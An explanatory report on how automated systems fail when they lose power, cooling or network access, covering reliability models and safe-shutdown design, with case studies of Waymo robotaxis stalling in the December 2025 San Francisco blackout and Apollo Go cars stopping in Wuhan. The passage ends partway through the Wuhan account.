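# Cascading failures when AI-controlled systems lose power, cooling or network, and how safe shutdown is designed

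## How the loss of one input spreads, and what a safe shutdown means

Machines that run without a person at the controls still depend on things outside them. A data centre draws electricity from a public grid and needs a cooling plant to remove its heat. A driverless taxi exchanges data over a mobile network, and when its software cannot resolve a scene, it queries remote assistance staff, who answer without steering the car. A nuclear power station needs electricity to run its own pumps. Each of these inputs is an external dependency, something a system needs but does not control.

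Many machines usually share the same supply, so its loss seldom affects only one of them. More failures can then follow in two ways. In a cascading failure, each failure causes the next by changing the load or inputs of another part. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent units fail for the same reason. Spare capacity protects well against a cascade but does little against a shared cause, which can disable the spare too.

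Most automated machines stop when they lose an input. This usually protects the machine and the people near it, but it can also cause problems elsewhere. A car that stops in a junction blocks the cars behind it, and a large electrical load that disconnects changes conditions for everything else on the grid. Some of these systems use machine learning to perceive or decide, while much of the equipment that shuts them down consists of relays, timers and valves that follow fixed rules. Failures spread in the same way through both.

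### Cascading failure

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large online services, defines a cascading failure as one that "grows over time as a result of positive feedback", meaning that each failure makes the next more likely. In the chapter's example, a service runs as several identical copies. When one copy fails from overload, its requests move to the remaining copies, and the added load eventually takes them all down.

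A small increase in load can determine whether a system survives the loss of one unit or fails completely. Suppose four units, such as servers, pumps or transformers, share a load equally, and each can carry 100. If they start at 70 each, the total is 280, and when one fails, the other three can carry the load at about 93 each. If they start at 80 each, the total is 320, and after one failure the other three would have to carry about 107 each, which exceeds their capacity. If one of those three fails first, the last two would have to carry 160 each, and they would fail as well.

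In general, N units of capacity C survive the loss of one if each starts with a load of no more than C(N − 1)/N. With a capacity of 100, the limit is 75 for four units and 90 for ten, so a large pool can run closer to its capacity than a small one. This margin covers only one loss. If four units start at 70 each and one fails, the other three run at about 93, and an operator still sees a working service. A second failure would end the service, because the last two units would have to carry 140 each. To survive two failures, the four units would have to start at 50 or less.

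Deliberately cutting load, which grid engineers call load shedding, costs less than keeping idle capacity, but a person or an automatic system must act fast enough. In the case where four units start at 80 each, dropping 20 of the total load of 320 (about 6%) would bring the three survivors down to 100 each, which they can just carry. Load shedding requires measuring the overload and sending commands before the next unit trips, so it may add an external dependency.

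### Common-cause failure

The usual protection against the loss of an input is a backup. If two standby generators each fail to start once in 100 demands, and the failure of one does not change the odds for the other, both fail together once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). Generators that share a fuel tank do not meet that condition, because a fuel problem can stop both.

Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, that there is still no agreed definition of a common-cause failure after almost five decades of analysis. The definitions they collect from the nuclear and space industries and from safety standards mostly describe two or more units that are out of action at about the same time because of a shared cause. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition explicitly excludes failures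 that result from a cascade. A single event can involve both kinds of failure. For example, a power cut can disable two cooling pumps at once, and the resulting heat can then disable the servers one after another.

Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic defect or event, and a coupling factor, which is what exposes several units to it. Coupling factors include identical software, the same maintenance crew, a common room and a shared external dependency. For example, two pumps of different make in different buildings will both stop if the transformer that feeds them fails. For this reason, their slides name power failure and loss of cooling among the specific causes that an analyst can enter individually in the reliability model.

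Where the data do not allow such detail, engineers commonly use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause. Let it be 10% for the two generators. Each generator's failure probability of 0.01 then divides into 0.001 for shared causes, which disable both, and 0.009 for troubles of its own. The probability that the pair fails is

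0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081,

or once in about 925 demands. Rausand and Lundteigen give a fuller formula for two units of which either one suffices and which staff test at regular intervals:

average probability of failure ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

Here λ is the rate at which hidden failures arise and τ is the time between tests. If each unit has an average failure probability of 1 in 100, then λτ = 0.02 and the pair fails about once in 900 demands. This is slightly more often than once in 925 because hidden failures accumulate between tests, so both generators are least reliable on the same days, just before the next test. In either calculation, the pair is about eleven times more likely to fail than it would be if the generators failed independently.

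Adding a third generator hardly helps. The independent part shrinks to 0.009³, which is negligible, but the shared part stays at 0.001, so all three fail together about once in 1,000 demands. If their failures were fully independent, this would happen once in a million demands. The model somewhat overstates the risk with three generators, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit, and a real flood or software fault may spare one. Still, once beta is more than a few per cent, the shared part dominates, and adding more identical units does not reduce it.

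The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2010) sets out a method for estimating the effect of common-cause hardware failures in Part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. As Rausand and Lundteigen describe it, the designer answers 37 questions on topics such as separation, diversity and training. The score gives a beta between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that decides on a shutdown, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. The 10% in the example is therefore the highest value in these ranges. Rausand and Lundteigen also report criticism that many of the questions are ambiguous even to designers and that the scores look somewhat arbitrary.

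Field data suggest higher betas. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures into independent and dependent ones. Their suggested betas range from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, with 12% for shutdown valves. A 2013 industry handbook had put the same equipment groups at 5% to 7%. With a beta of 20%, both generators in the example would fail together about once in 480 demands. The figures are averages over sites that differed widely (some had no common-cause events for certain equipment), and they cover equipment such as valves, detectors and transmitters, so they are not reliable estimates for generators or servers. They do suggest that designers have assumed more independence than their equipment had.

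Designers can reduce these coupling factors by putting the units in separate places, feeding them from separate supplies, and making them different from each other. US nuclear regulation has a similar requirement. According to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, an alternate source of AC power must have "minimum potential for common mode failure" with the plant's outside supply or its own emergency sources.

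### Networks that depend on each other

Power and communication networks depend on each other. A power station needs control signals, and the equipment that carries them needs electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) built the best-known mathematical model of such a pair in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*.

Their model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Each node in A is paired with one in B, and the two depend on each other. The calculation starts by removing a random fraction of the nodes in A, and their partners in B fail at once. The removal breaks A into clusters, and in the model only the giant cluster, which still spans a substantial share of the network, can function. Nodes outside it fail, and so do their partners in B, which breaks B up further and causes more failures in A. This continues until no more nodes fail.

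The model has an exact solution for networks with random links. If k is the average number of links per node, the coupled pair keeps a functioning giant cluster only if at least a fraction 2.4554/k of the nodes survives the initial damage. For a single random network, the limit is 1/k. With four links per node, a single network holds together until about 75% of its nodes are gone, while the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39%. The functioning part of the single network shrinks gradually to nothing, but in the coupled pair about 31% of the nodes still work at the threshold and none do after slightly more initial damage.

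Close to the threshold, chance decides whether the system collapses. In a preprint under the same title, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) simulated pairs of networks with 128,000 nodes each, starting just past the threshold for collapse. Some runs settled with a working core, and others fragmented completely. The calculated curve for the cascade also stays nearly flat for several stages before it falls to zero, so a collapsing system can look for a while as if it had stabilised.

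A single network with a few very well-connected hubs withstands random damage well, because a random failure will probably miss the hubs. When two such networks depend on each other, they lose that advantage, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node fails.

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with the blackout that hit much of Italy on 28 September 2003. By their account, failing power stations took down communication nodes, whose loss took down more power stations. They used the real locations of power stations and Internet servers but set the dependencies by a rule of thumb, linking each server to the nearest power station. The Italian example therefore demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't establish how much of the actual blackout it accounts for.

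The model is topological, meaning that it represents only the pattern of links and not the electricity flowing through them. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) raised the main objection to this kind of model, though it addressed earlier studies of single power grids and did not discuss the coupled model. In many topological models, a failed node's load passes to its neighbours. In a real grid, current redistributes over all available paths according to Kirchhoff's laws, so the next line to overload may be far away, and a direct neighbour may carry less than before.

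To test how well measures based on topology predict blackout size, Hines and colleagues compared two of them with a simulation that recalculates power flows after each failure. They used data for 40 areas of the eastern United States grid and a standard test network, and removed up to ten nodes at a time, either at random or in planned attacks. The topological measures and blackout size showed similar trends when averaged over many runs, but agreed poorly in individual runs. The correlation between lost connections and blackout size was 0.48 over all simulations and only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut fewer than 10% of the connections to generators produced very large blackouts. The two approaches also gave different results for which nodes most need protection. In the power-flow simulation, removing the ten nodes with the most traffic blacked out 72% of the load on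 average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten with the least traffic. An earlier topological study had argued that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate harm.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, including Hines, later tested the coupled model directly in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014). They joined a model of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes, to a communication network of nearly the same shape. They varied the share of nodes with a link between the two networks, disabled 5% of the nodes at random, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each setting. Under the topological rules of Buldyrev and colleagues, which let links spread failures but not help contain them, more coupling always made the outcome worse. But when they calculated the power flows and let a control centre use the communication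 links to spot overloads and shed load, more coupling made the grid more robust. This held even in a version where communication nodes could fail when they lost local power.

In one physics-based version, where the generators and loads at a node tripped as soon as the node lost its communication partner, coupling the power and communication networks did harm. Korkali and colleagues consider that rule extreme and unrealistic for a power grid, because the industry tries to keep failures in one network from causing failures in the other, mainly by giving communication equipment backup batteries. Outside the grid, it is normal for a machine that works near people to stop at once when it loses its communication link.

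Studies disagree on how closely networks should be coupled. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), a model study based on connected power grids, found that a moderate number of links between two grids cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, because the neighbour could absorb extra load. Beyond a certain point, more links raised the chance again. In simulations by Korkali and colleagues, the best choice was always no coupling or full coupling. All these results come from simulations with simplified physics, and together they make the number of links a poor guide to risk. How a unit behaves when a link fails matters more, as does whether a local reserve, such as the batteries of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), gives it time to do anything other than drop out.

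### Safe states and ways of stopping

Designers decide what a unit does after a failure. They start with the safe state, the condition that a system is meant to reach when it can no longer work properly. For a metal press, the safe state is standing still, which isn't possible for an aircraft in flight.

A fail-safe system moves to its safe state without further action when it loses power or signal. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, perhaps at reduced capacity, because stopping is itself dangerous. It therefore needs backup parts that won't fail from the same cause, or a fallback controller, a simpler program that takes over from the main one. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that publications on automated driving, and to a large extent the car industry's safety standards, use such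 terms without defining them. They propose a third term, fail-degraded. A manufacturer's claim that a vehicle is fail-operational therefore means little unless the manufacturer also states which functions continue and at what level of performance.

The classic way to build a fail-safe device is de-energise-to-trip. An electric current holds the device in its working position, and a spring or gravity moves it to the safe position when the current stops. For example, a magnet can hold a gas valve open against a spring. A broken wire, a blown fuse or a power cut will each close the valve, so nobody needs to predict which will happen. The drawback is an occasional false alarm, because the valve also closes when only its own supply has failed and the plant is in good order. This is a nuisance with one valve, but if a thousand valves share a supply, a brief voltage dip may close them all, and the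 safety devices themselves then produce a common-cause stop.

A hung computer can be harder to notice than one that has lost power, because it may leave its outputs frozen at the last value, with a motor still turning. A watchdog timer guards against this with a counter, often in a separate chip, that the main program must restart at short intervals. If the program hangs, the counter runs out and the timer triggers a corrective action, such as a reboot or a move to the safe state. The timer does not detect a program that calculates wrong results but still restarts the counter on time.

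The same idea can protect against a lost connection. Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which restarts with every command from Earth. If it runs out, the onboard computer treats the receiver as failed and may switch to a spare, put the craft into a protective mode, or do both. Trying to restore contact makes sense for a machine that no technician can reach. Designers of ground vehicles or factory robots have to choose how the machine responds to lost contact, because a timer that only stops the machine will turn a network fault into a halt. If all the machines depend on one server and use the same time limit, losing contact with it will stop them all at nearly the same time.

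Safety also depends on how a machine stops. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes them for industrial robot arms. In category 0, the control system cuts the power immediately. In category 1, it brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. In category 2, it brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

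A category 0 stop needs the least working equipment, so Universal Robots uses it when the robot exceeds a safety limit or when the safety controls themselves have a fault. It also gives the least control over movement. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that the arm can leave its programmed path. On other machines, the moving parts may coast for a time, so Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to keep out of the area until the parts have stopped. A category 1 stop keeps the robot on its path, but braking this way uses power. If the electricity has failed, a controlled stop needs stored energy, such as a battery large enough for the last few seconds of movement.

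Work can resume quickly after a category 2 stop, but the drives remain live, so a control fault could set the machine moving again. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor manufacturer's summary of the European version of the standard, categories 0 and 1 may be used to shut down a machine in the event of danger, but category 2 may not. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, a trade-press article on the corresponding American standard, notes that a category 0 circuit needs relays that do not hold their position without power, and that someone must reset the machine afterwards. Requiring a reset is a sensible precaution for one robot behind a fence, but in a large fleet the outage may continue after its cause has ended, until staff have reached every machine.

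An automated road vehicle that cannot complete its trip should reach a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. Regulators and operators disagree about whether a traffic lane is an acceptable place to stop.

For the press, the robot arm and the valve, designers could assess how a single machine stops and assume that its surroundings would stay normal. Other machines would keep running, traffic would flow around the stopped machine, the grid would be unaffected, and a technician would be available. These assumptions all fail at once when many machines lose an external input they share, even if each machine's own safeguards work as intended. A stop that is safe for one machine may not be safe when all of them stop together.

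## Waymo robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across the same area. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless cars in the city. The cars run on batteries, so the power cut did not stop them directly, but by early evening many had stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and Waymo suspended its service.

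Waymo's driving software, the Waymo Driver, uses machine learning to perceive the car's surroundings and predict how other road users will move. The stoppage, however, resulted from a precaution that Waymo had adopted when its fleet was small.

### From dark signals to waiting cars

Waymo (2026) gives the most detailed account, in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. In some cases, a car first requests confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer.

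Requests for remote assistance normally have little effect on traffic. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a 2026 letter that agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. At some of the dark signals, however, the cars depended on remote assistance and stayed where they were until a person answered.

Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon and, by its account, its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, it began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next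 day, except in places still without power.

The filing does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. Night fell at about the same time, which may have contributed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published days after the blackout, states that the same confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. This would be expected of a shared team with a fixed capacity, since nobody notices a problem until requests arrive faster than the team can answer them.

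The failure spread in both ways. The dark signals were a common cause, since they prompted requests from many cars during the same hours. Once all the agents were busy, the cars also affected each other, because each new request lengthened the wait for the rest. Stopped cars then blocked the streets, which may have produced further requests, although Waymo has published no data on this. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free one car before they could move the next.

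According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car that loses communication with remote staff can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. This fallback probably never came into play in December, because Waymo attributes the stops to slow answers and does not mention a lost connection. A limit on waiting time could have covered both slow answers and lost connections. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, described such a rule to the same senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). If a remote specialist does not respond "for whatever reason", the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Waymo's account of the blackout mentions no equivalent limit for a car at a dark signal.

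### What the count of 1,593 stops measures

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", or just under two per car on average. The CPUC defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo reported that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, staff retrieved the car, including some cars that had already parked out of the way of traffic.

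*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly reported nearly 1,600 stoppages. Several other accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis were affected, which cannot be right because only 829 Waymo cars entered the area.

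Waymo cautioned that not all the stops were related to dark signals. Some may have resulted from erratic driving by other people, congestion, or routine situations such as a crowded merge. Waymo also said that only an expert reviewing each stop could determine whether the car had really needed remote help.

These caveats mean that the count overstates how often a dark signal stopped a car for two minutes or more. It also understates the obstruction, because it leaves out shorter stops and counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. The CPUC had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's answer gave no durations. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. Each counted stop lasted at least two minutes by definition, so the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours of standing time.

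Waymo reported in its blog post that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than 23 for every 100 crossings. But Waymo has not said how many of the crossings followed a confirmation from a remote agent, so they are weak evidence of how the cars would have managed on their own.

### What the city recorded

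At the hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials described their attempts to reach Waymo to a committee of the Board of Supervisors, San Francisco's legislature. KQED reported that one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's hotline for first responders.

The business magazine Fast Company later reviewed hundreds of pages of records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. According to a summary by GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, San Francisco's dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times during the blackout, for a total of almost three hours, while 911 calls rose by 40%. If the 53-minute hold was one of the 31, the other calls averaged about four minutes. The records also show six Waymos at a blocked intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more across a road at Alamo Square.

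According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes. Stalled cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. GSMinfo puts the delay in reaching the substation at several minutes, and no source claims that it prolonged the outage.

Waymo's spokesperson counted 62 manual retrievals, KQED reported, and SFCTA counted at least 63. Both numbers are consistent with the filing, in which less than 4% of the 1,593 stops, or at most 63, ended without the car driving on. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks handled nearly all of the retrievals. First responders moved two cars themselves, according to Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, objected that her colleagues were becoming "a default roadside assistance", The Voice of San Francisco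 reported.

At the hearing, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge of requests that had delayed answers to the cars, according to SFCTA. Fire crews use the hotline as a backup when a driverless car will not move, but it slowed down at the same time as the service it was meant to back up.

It is unclear who prompted the suspension at 5:55 pm. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he had heard Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles, that he called the company's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the road, and that Waymo complied (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo's filing presents the decision as a response to street conditions and does not mention the mayor. The company told the San Francisco Chronicle that its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had kept a line of communication open (*Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis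 during S.F. power outages*, reprinted in Mass Transit). If the mayor's account is complete, the suspension depended on his personal access to an executive at a time when dispatchers were waiting on hold.

### A queue example

A simple, illustrative calculation with assumed inputs helps explain why a remote team can cope for hours and then fall behind. Senator Markey pointed out in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that none of the seven companies that answered his questions about remote assistance, including Waymo, disclosed how often its staff intervene.

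Suppose 800 cars are driving among dark signals. Each sends a request after every 4 minutes of driving and stands still until an agent has dealt with it, which takes the agent 30 seconds. If 70 agents are all busy, they complete 140 requests a minute. A car sends one request per cycle of driving and standing, so if a stop lasts T minutes, the 800 cars send 800/(4 + T) requests a minute. The queue settles at the length where the two rates are equal. In general, with N cars, D minutes of driving between requests, S minutes per request and c agents,

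T = NS/c − D.

With 70 agents, the length of a stop, T, is 800 × 0.5/70 − 4, or about 1.7 minutes, including the 30-second call, and 240 cars are stopped at any moment. With 35 agents, a stop lasts about 7.4 minutes, more than four times as long, and 520 cars are stopped at any moment.

The formula holds only while every agent is busy. With 89 agents, the queue would disappear if requests arrived evenly, and each stop would last the 30 seconds of the call. In practice requests come in bunches, so some cars would still wait. The table shows how the result changes when one input changes at a time.

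| Situation | Average stop | Cars standing at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cars, 70 agents, a request every 4 minutes, 30 seconds per call | 1.7 minutes | 240 |
| 35 agents | 7.4 minutes | 520 |
| 45 seconds per call | 4.6 minutes | about 427 |
| 89 agents | 0.5 minutes | about 89 |
| A request every 8 minutes | 0.5 minutes | about 47 |
| 630 cars | 0.5 minutes | 70 |

The queue's length is limited because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. The system settles with every agent working at full speed and a large part of the fleet stopped in the road. The number of completed calls would be at a record high that evening, so a supervisor who looked only at that number would miss the stopped cars.

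Small changes have large effects near the limit. If calls take 50% longer, for instance because the scenes are more confusing, each stop lasts nearly three times as long. Withdrawing 170 of the 800 cars, about a fifth, removes the queue without extra staff, much as load shedding relieves a power grid by cutting electrical demand.

The example probably exaggerates what happened in December. With 35 agents, the cars would make 1,593 long stops in about 23 minutes, whereas Waymo logged that many over 11 hours. The 829 cars were also not necessarily all in the area at the same time. With 70 agents, the average stop is shorter than two minutes, so many stops would be missing from the CPUC's count even though 240 cars were standing still.

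### What the figure of 70 operators counts

The number of agents in the example comes from Waymo. *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's post of 17 February, gives about 70 as the number on duty worldwide at any given time, whereas KQED reported that Waymo employs 70 remote operators. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 working hours a week, or nearly 300 full-time staff at 40 hours each.

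These 70 people served a fleet of 3,000 cars in six US cities, about 43 cars each. They include the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police and towing. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software also sends each request only to an agent with the right certification. Fewer than 70 people would therefore have been free to answer cars in San Francisco, unless Waymo called in more. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told the hearing that the company adjusts the number of agents to demand. But the figure of 70 dates from two months after the blackout, and Waymo has not published the number on duty that evening.

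About half the agents work in the Philippines, which angered Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, one of the sponsors of the hearing. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the blackout, KQED reported. His claim holds for transmission time. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 250 milliseconds from its overseas centres and 150 from those in the United States, a difference that hardly matters when cars wait for minutes. Distance also offers some protection, since a power cut in California does not affect the power supply to an office in the Philippines. The problem was a shortage of available agents, regardless of location.

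### Waymo's fixes and its critics

Waymo made two changes to address the overload. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces the number of requests, according to Waymo's filing. Wang reported that Jain told the hearing that cars at dark lights in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

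Marking the region should have a larger effect than the alert, because it reduces requests and so can prevent the queue altogether. The alert can save at most part of the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. In the example, doubling the driving time between requests helps more than adding 19 agents.

It also removes a check that Waymo said it introduced "out of an abundance of caution". Knowing about a regional outage can help confirm that a signal is dark, but not that other drivers at the intersection will take turns. Waymo has released no results on how its cars cross dark signals without confirmation. Someone must also detect the outage and send the message over a working network, and in an earthquake the mobile network might fail along with the lights.

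Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Fortune reported his view that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems, which by Waymo's timeline was at about 5 pm, nearly an hour before it did. The event supports his case for withdrawing cars early. But ending rides alone does not clear the streets, because empty cars still have to cross intersections with dark traffic signals to reach their depots, and some of Waymo's facilities had lost power. Waymo therefore had the cars pull over first, then brought them back in waves.

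Missy Cummings said the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures, according to an article in Cyprus Mail. She directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and once advised the US road safety regulator. Waymo already has four remote operations centres and can shift work between them. This protects against losing one centre, but handling a surge in demand requires more staff, whom the company would have to keep available for rare events.

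Koopman and Cummings agree that operators should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size, to prove that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman added that after seeing a blackout go wrong, regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. Waymo replied that it had set up its confirmation procedure during early deployment and was now adapting it to its present scale. That largely concedes the point about size, since the company had not noticed before the blackout that it had outgrown the procedure. But Waymo told the CPUC in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its rulemaking.

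### California's rules of 2026

California had already passed a law in 2024 that addresses hotline delays like the dispatcher's 53-minute wait. From 1 July 2026, AB 1777 requires operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

On 28 April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the driving permits, announced new regulations that include the 30-second limit. They also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless vehicles by electronic message (geofencing). The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet out of the area, and no more vehicles may enter. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists other provisions, including standards for remote staff and mandatory reports on immobilised vehicles. Some provisions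 took effect at once, and others follow in stages.

The geofencing rule settled a dispute from the hearing. The fire and emergency departments had recommended linking their "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software, but Sam Cooper, the company's incident response manager, had declined to commit to doing so. Wang reported that Pat Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, described a Waymo that entered such an area during the blackout and that a firefighter dealt with in person.

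Both rules improve communication between the city and the company, but neither limits how long a car may wait for its own remote staff. The two-minute deadline applies to the manufacturer's instruction, which a car stuck behind other cars cannot follow. An operator could answer every fire crew within 30 seconds and still have hundreds of cars waiting for remote staff. The hotline rule might draw staff away from the cars if the same people handle both.

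The DMV can now also restrict an operator's fleet size, or where and in what weather its vehicles drive, when public safety requires it. Koopman and Cummings proposed something similar, but they wanted proof before a fleet grows, whereas a restriction usually follows an incident.

### Later stoppages

Waymo's cars were stranded again on 4 July 2026, three days after the hotline deadline, when dozens got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks in the Presidio, a park in the north of San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some ran out of power and needed towing, and that nobody was hurt. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that it took several hours to clear the cars.

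In the July 4th incident, the cars ran short of charge. A traffic jam drains a car's battery and blocks its way to a charger. Marking a blackout region would not have helped, because the traffic lights were not the problem. A car with an empty battery is also harder to remove than one waiting for a remote response, because no remote message can move it. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Lurie contacted the state about the incident.

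In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, and it tightened the weather limits on its cars. On 18 November, during heavy rain in San Francisco, several cars stopped at flooded intersections and blocked them. Waymo paused the service there at about 11 am, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo has not explained the stops, so it is unclear whether the tighter limits caused them. For a single car, stopping is clearly a better error than driving into water, but a row of stopped cars affects the street behind it much as the blackout did.

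Although none of these events involved a large power cut that would directly test the blackout fixes, they suggest that Waymo had dealt with one trigger and that others could still stop many cars at once. City records also suggest this. According to GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company review, San Francisco bus drivers had reported more than 100 problems with Waymos, and the emergency department was logging dozens of incidents a month. Cummings estimated that each such delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve. The mayor's office now considers the cars reliable in normal conditions but prone to failure in unusual ones, and it uses geofences to keep them away from large events. The fleet has grown from about 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout to more than 4,000.

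Outsiders cannot easily check whether the stops are becoming rarer or shorter relative to the size of the fleet. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece by a climate campaigner, says Waymo reports its stoppages to the CPUC every quarter but has redacted where cars stop away from the kerb and for how long. When Waymo released the 1,593 figure, it said it still claimed confidentiality for those reports. Lurie, whom Hatlestad describes as a former champion of Waymo, has warned the state that stalled cars could block ambulances and fire crews in a real emergency.

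The clearest change is that Waymo suspends service earlier. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the company suspended its Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November 2026, after several days of talks with the city and before the next storms arrived. In December 2025, Waymo had waited until cars were already blocking intersections. Suspending service early keeps the fleet off the road when problems begin, so no queue forms and no cars need towing. However, this depends on a forecast, and there was none for the substation fire.

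## Robotaxis that stopped in traffic in Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, a large city in central China, many of them in the middle of the road. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Nobody reported a visible trigger like the power cut in San Francisco three months earlier. Apollo Go's cars are classed as level 4, which means that they are meant to handle their own failures without a human driver.

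### Stranded on the ring roads

Wuhan's police began receiving calls about stopped cars at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a notice early the next morning, they attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure" and said nobody was hurt. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a video in which a traffic officer says at least 100 cars were affected. Later reports give figures from about 80 to 200. Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so the fault probably affected a large part of the fleet but not all of it.

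Some cars stopped on Wuhan's ring roads, which are elevated and have no traffic lights. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane with traffic passing on both sides, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News.

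One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Jiemian that a journey of about 20 minutes had taken nearly two hours. His car stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road, and he could not reach customer service. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". According to the Hong Kong news report *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* (HK01), the car drove itself to the shoulder at about 10 pm. Lu stayed inside until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at about 11 pm.

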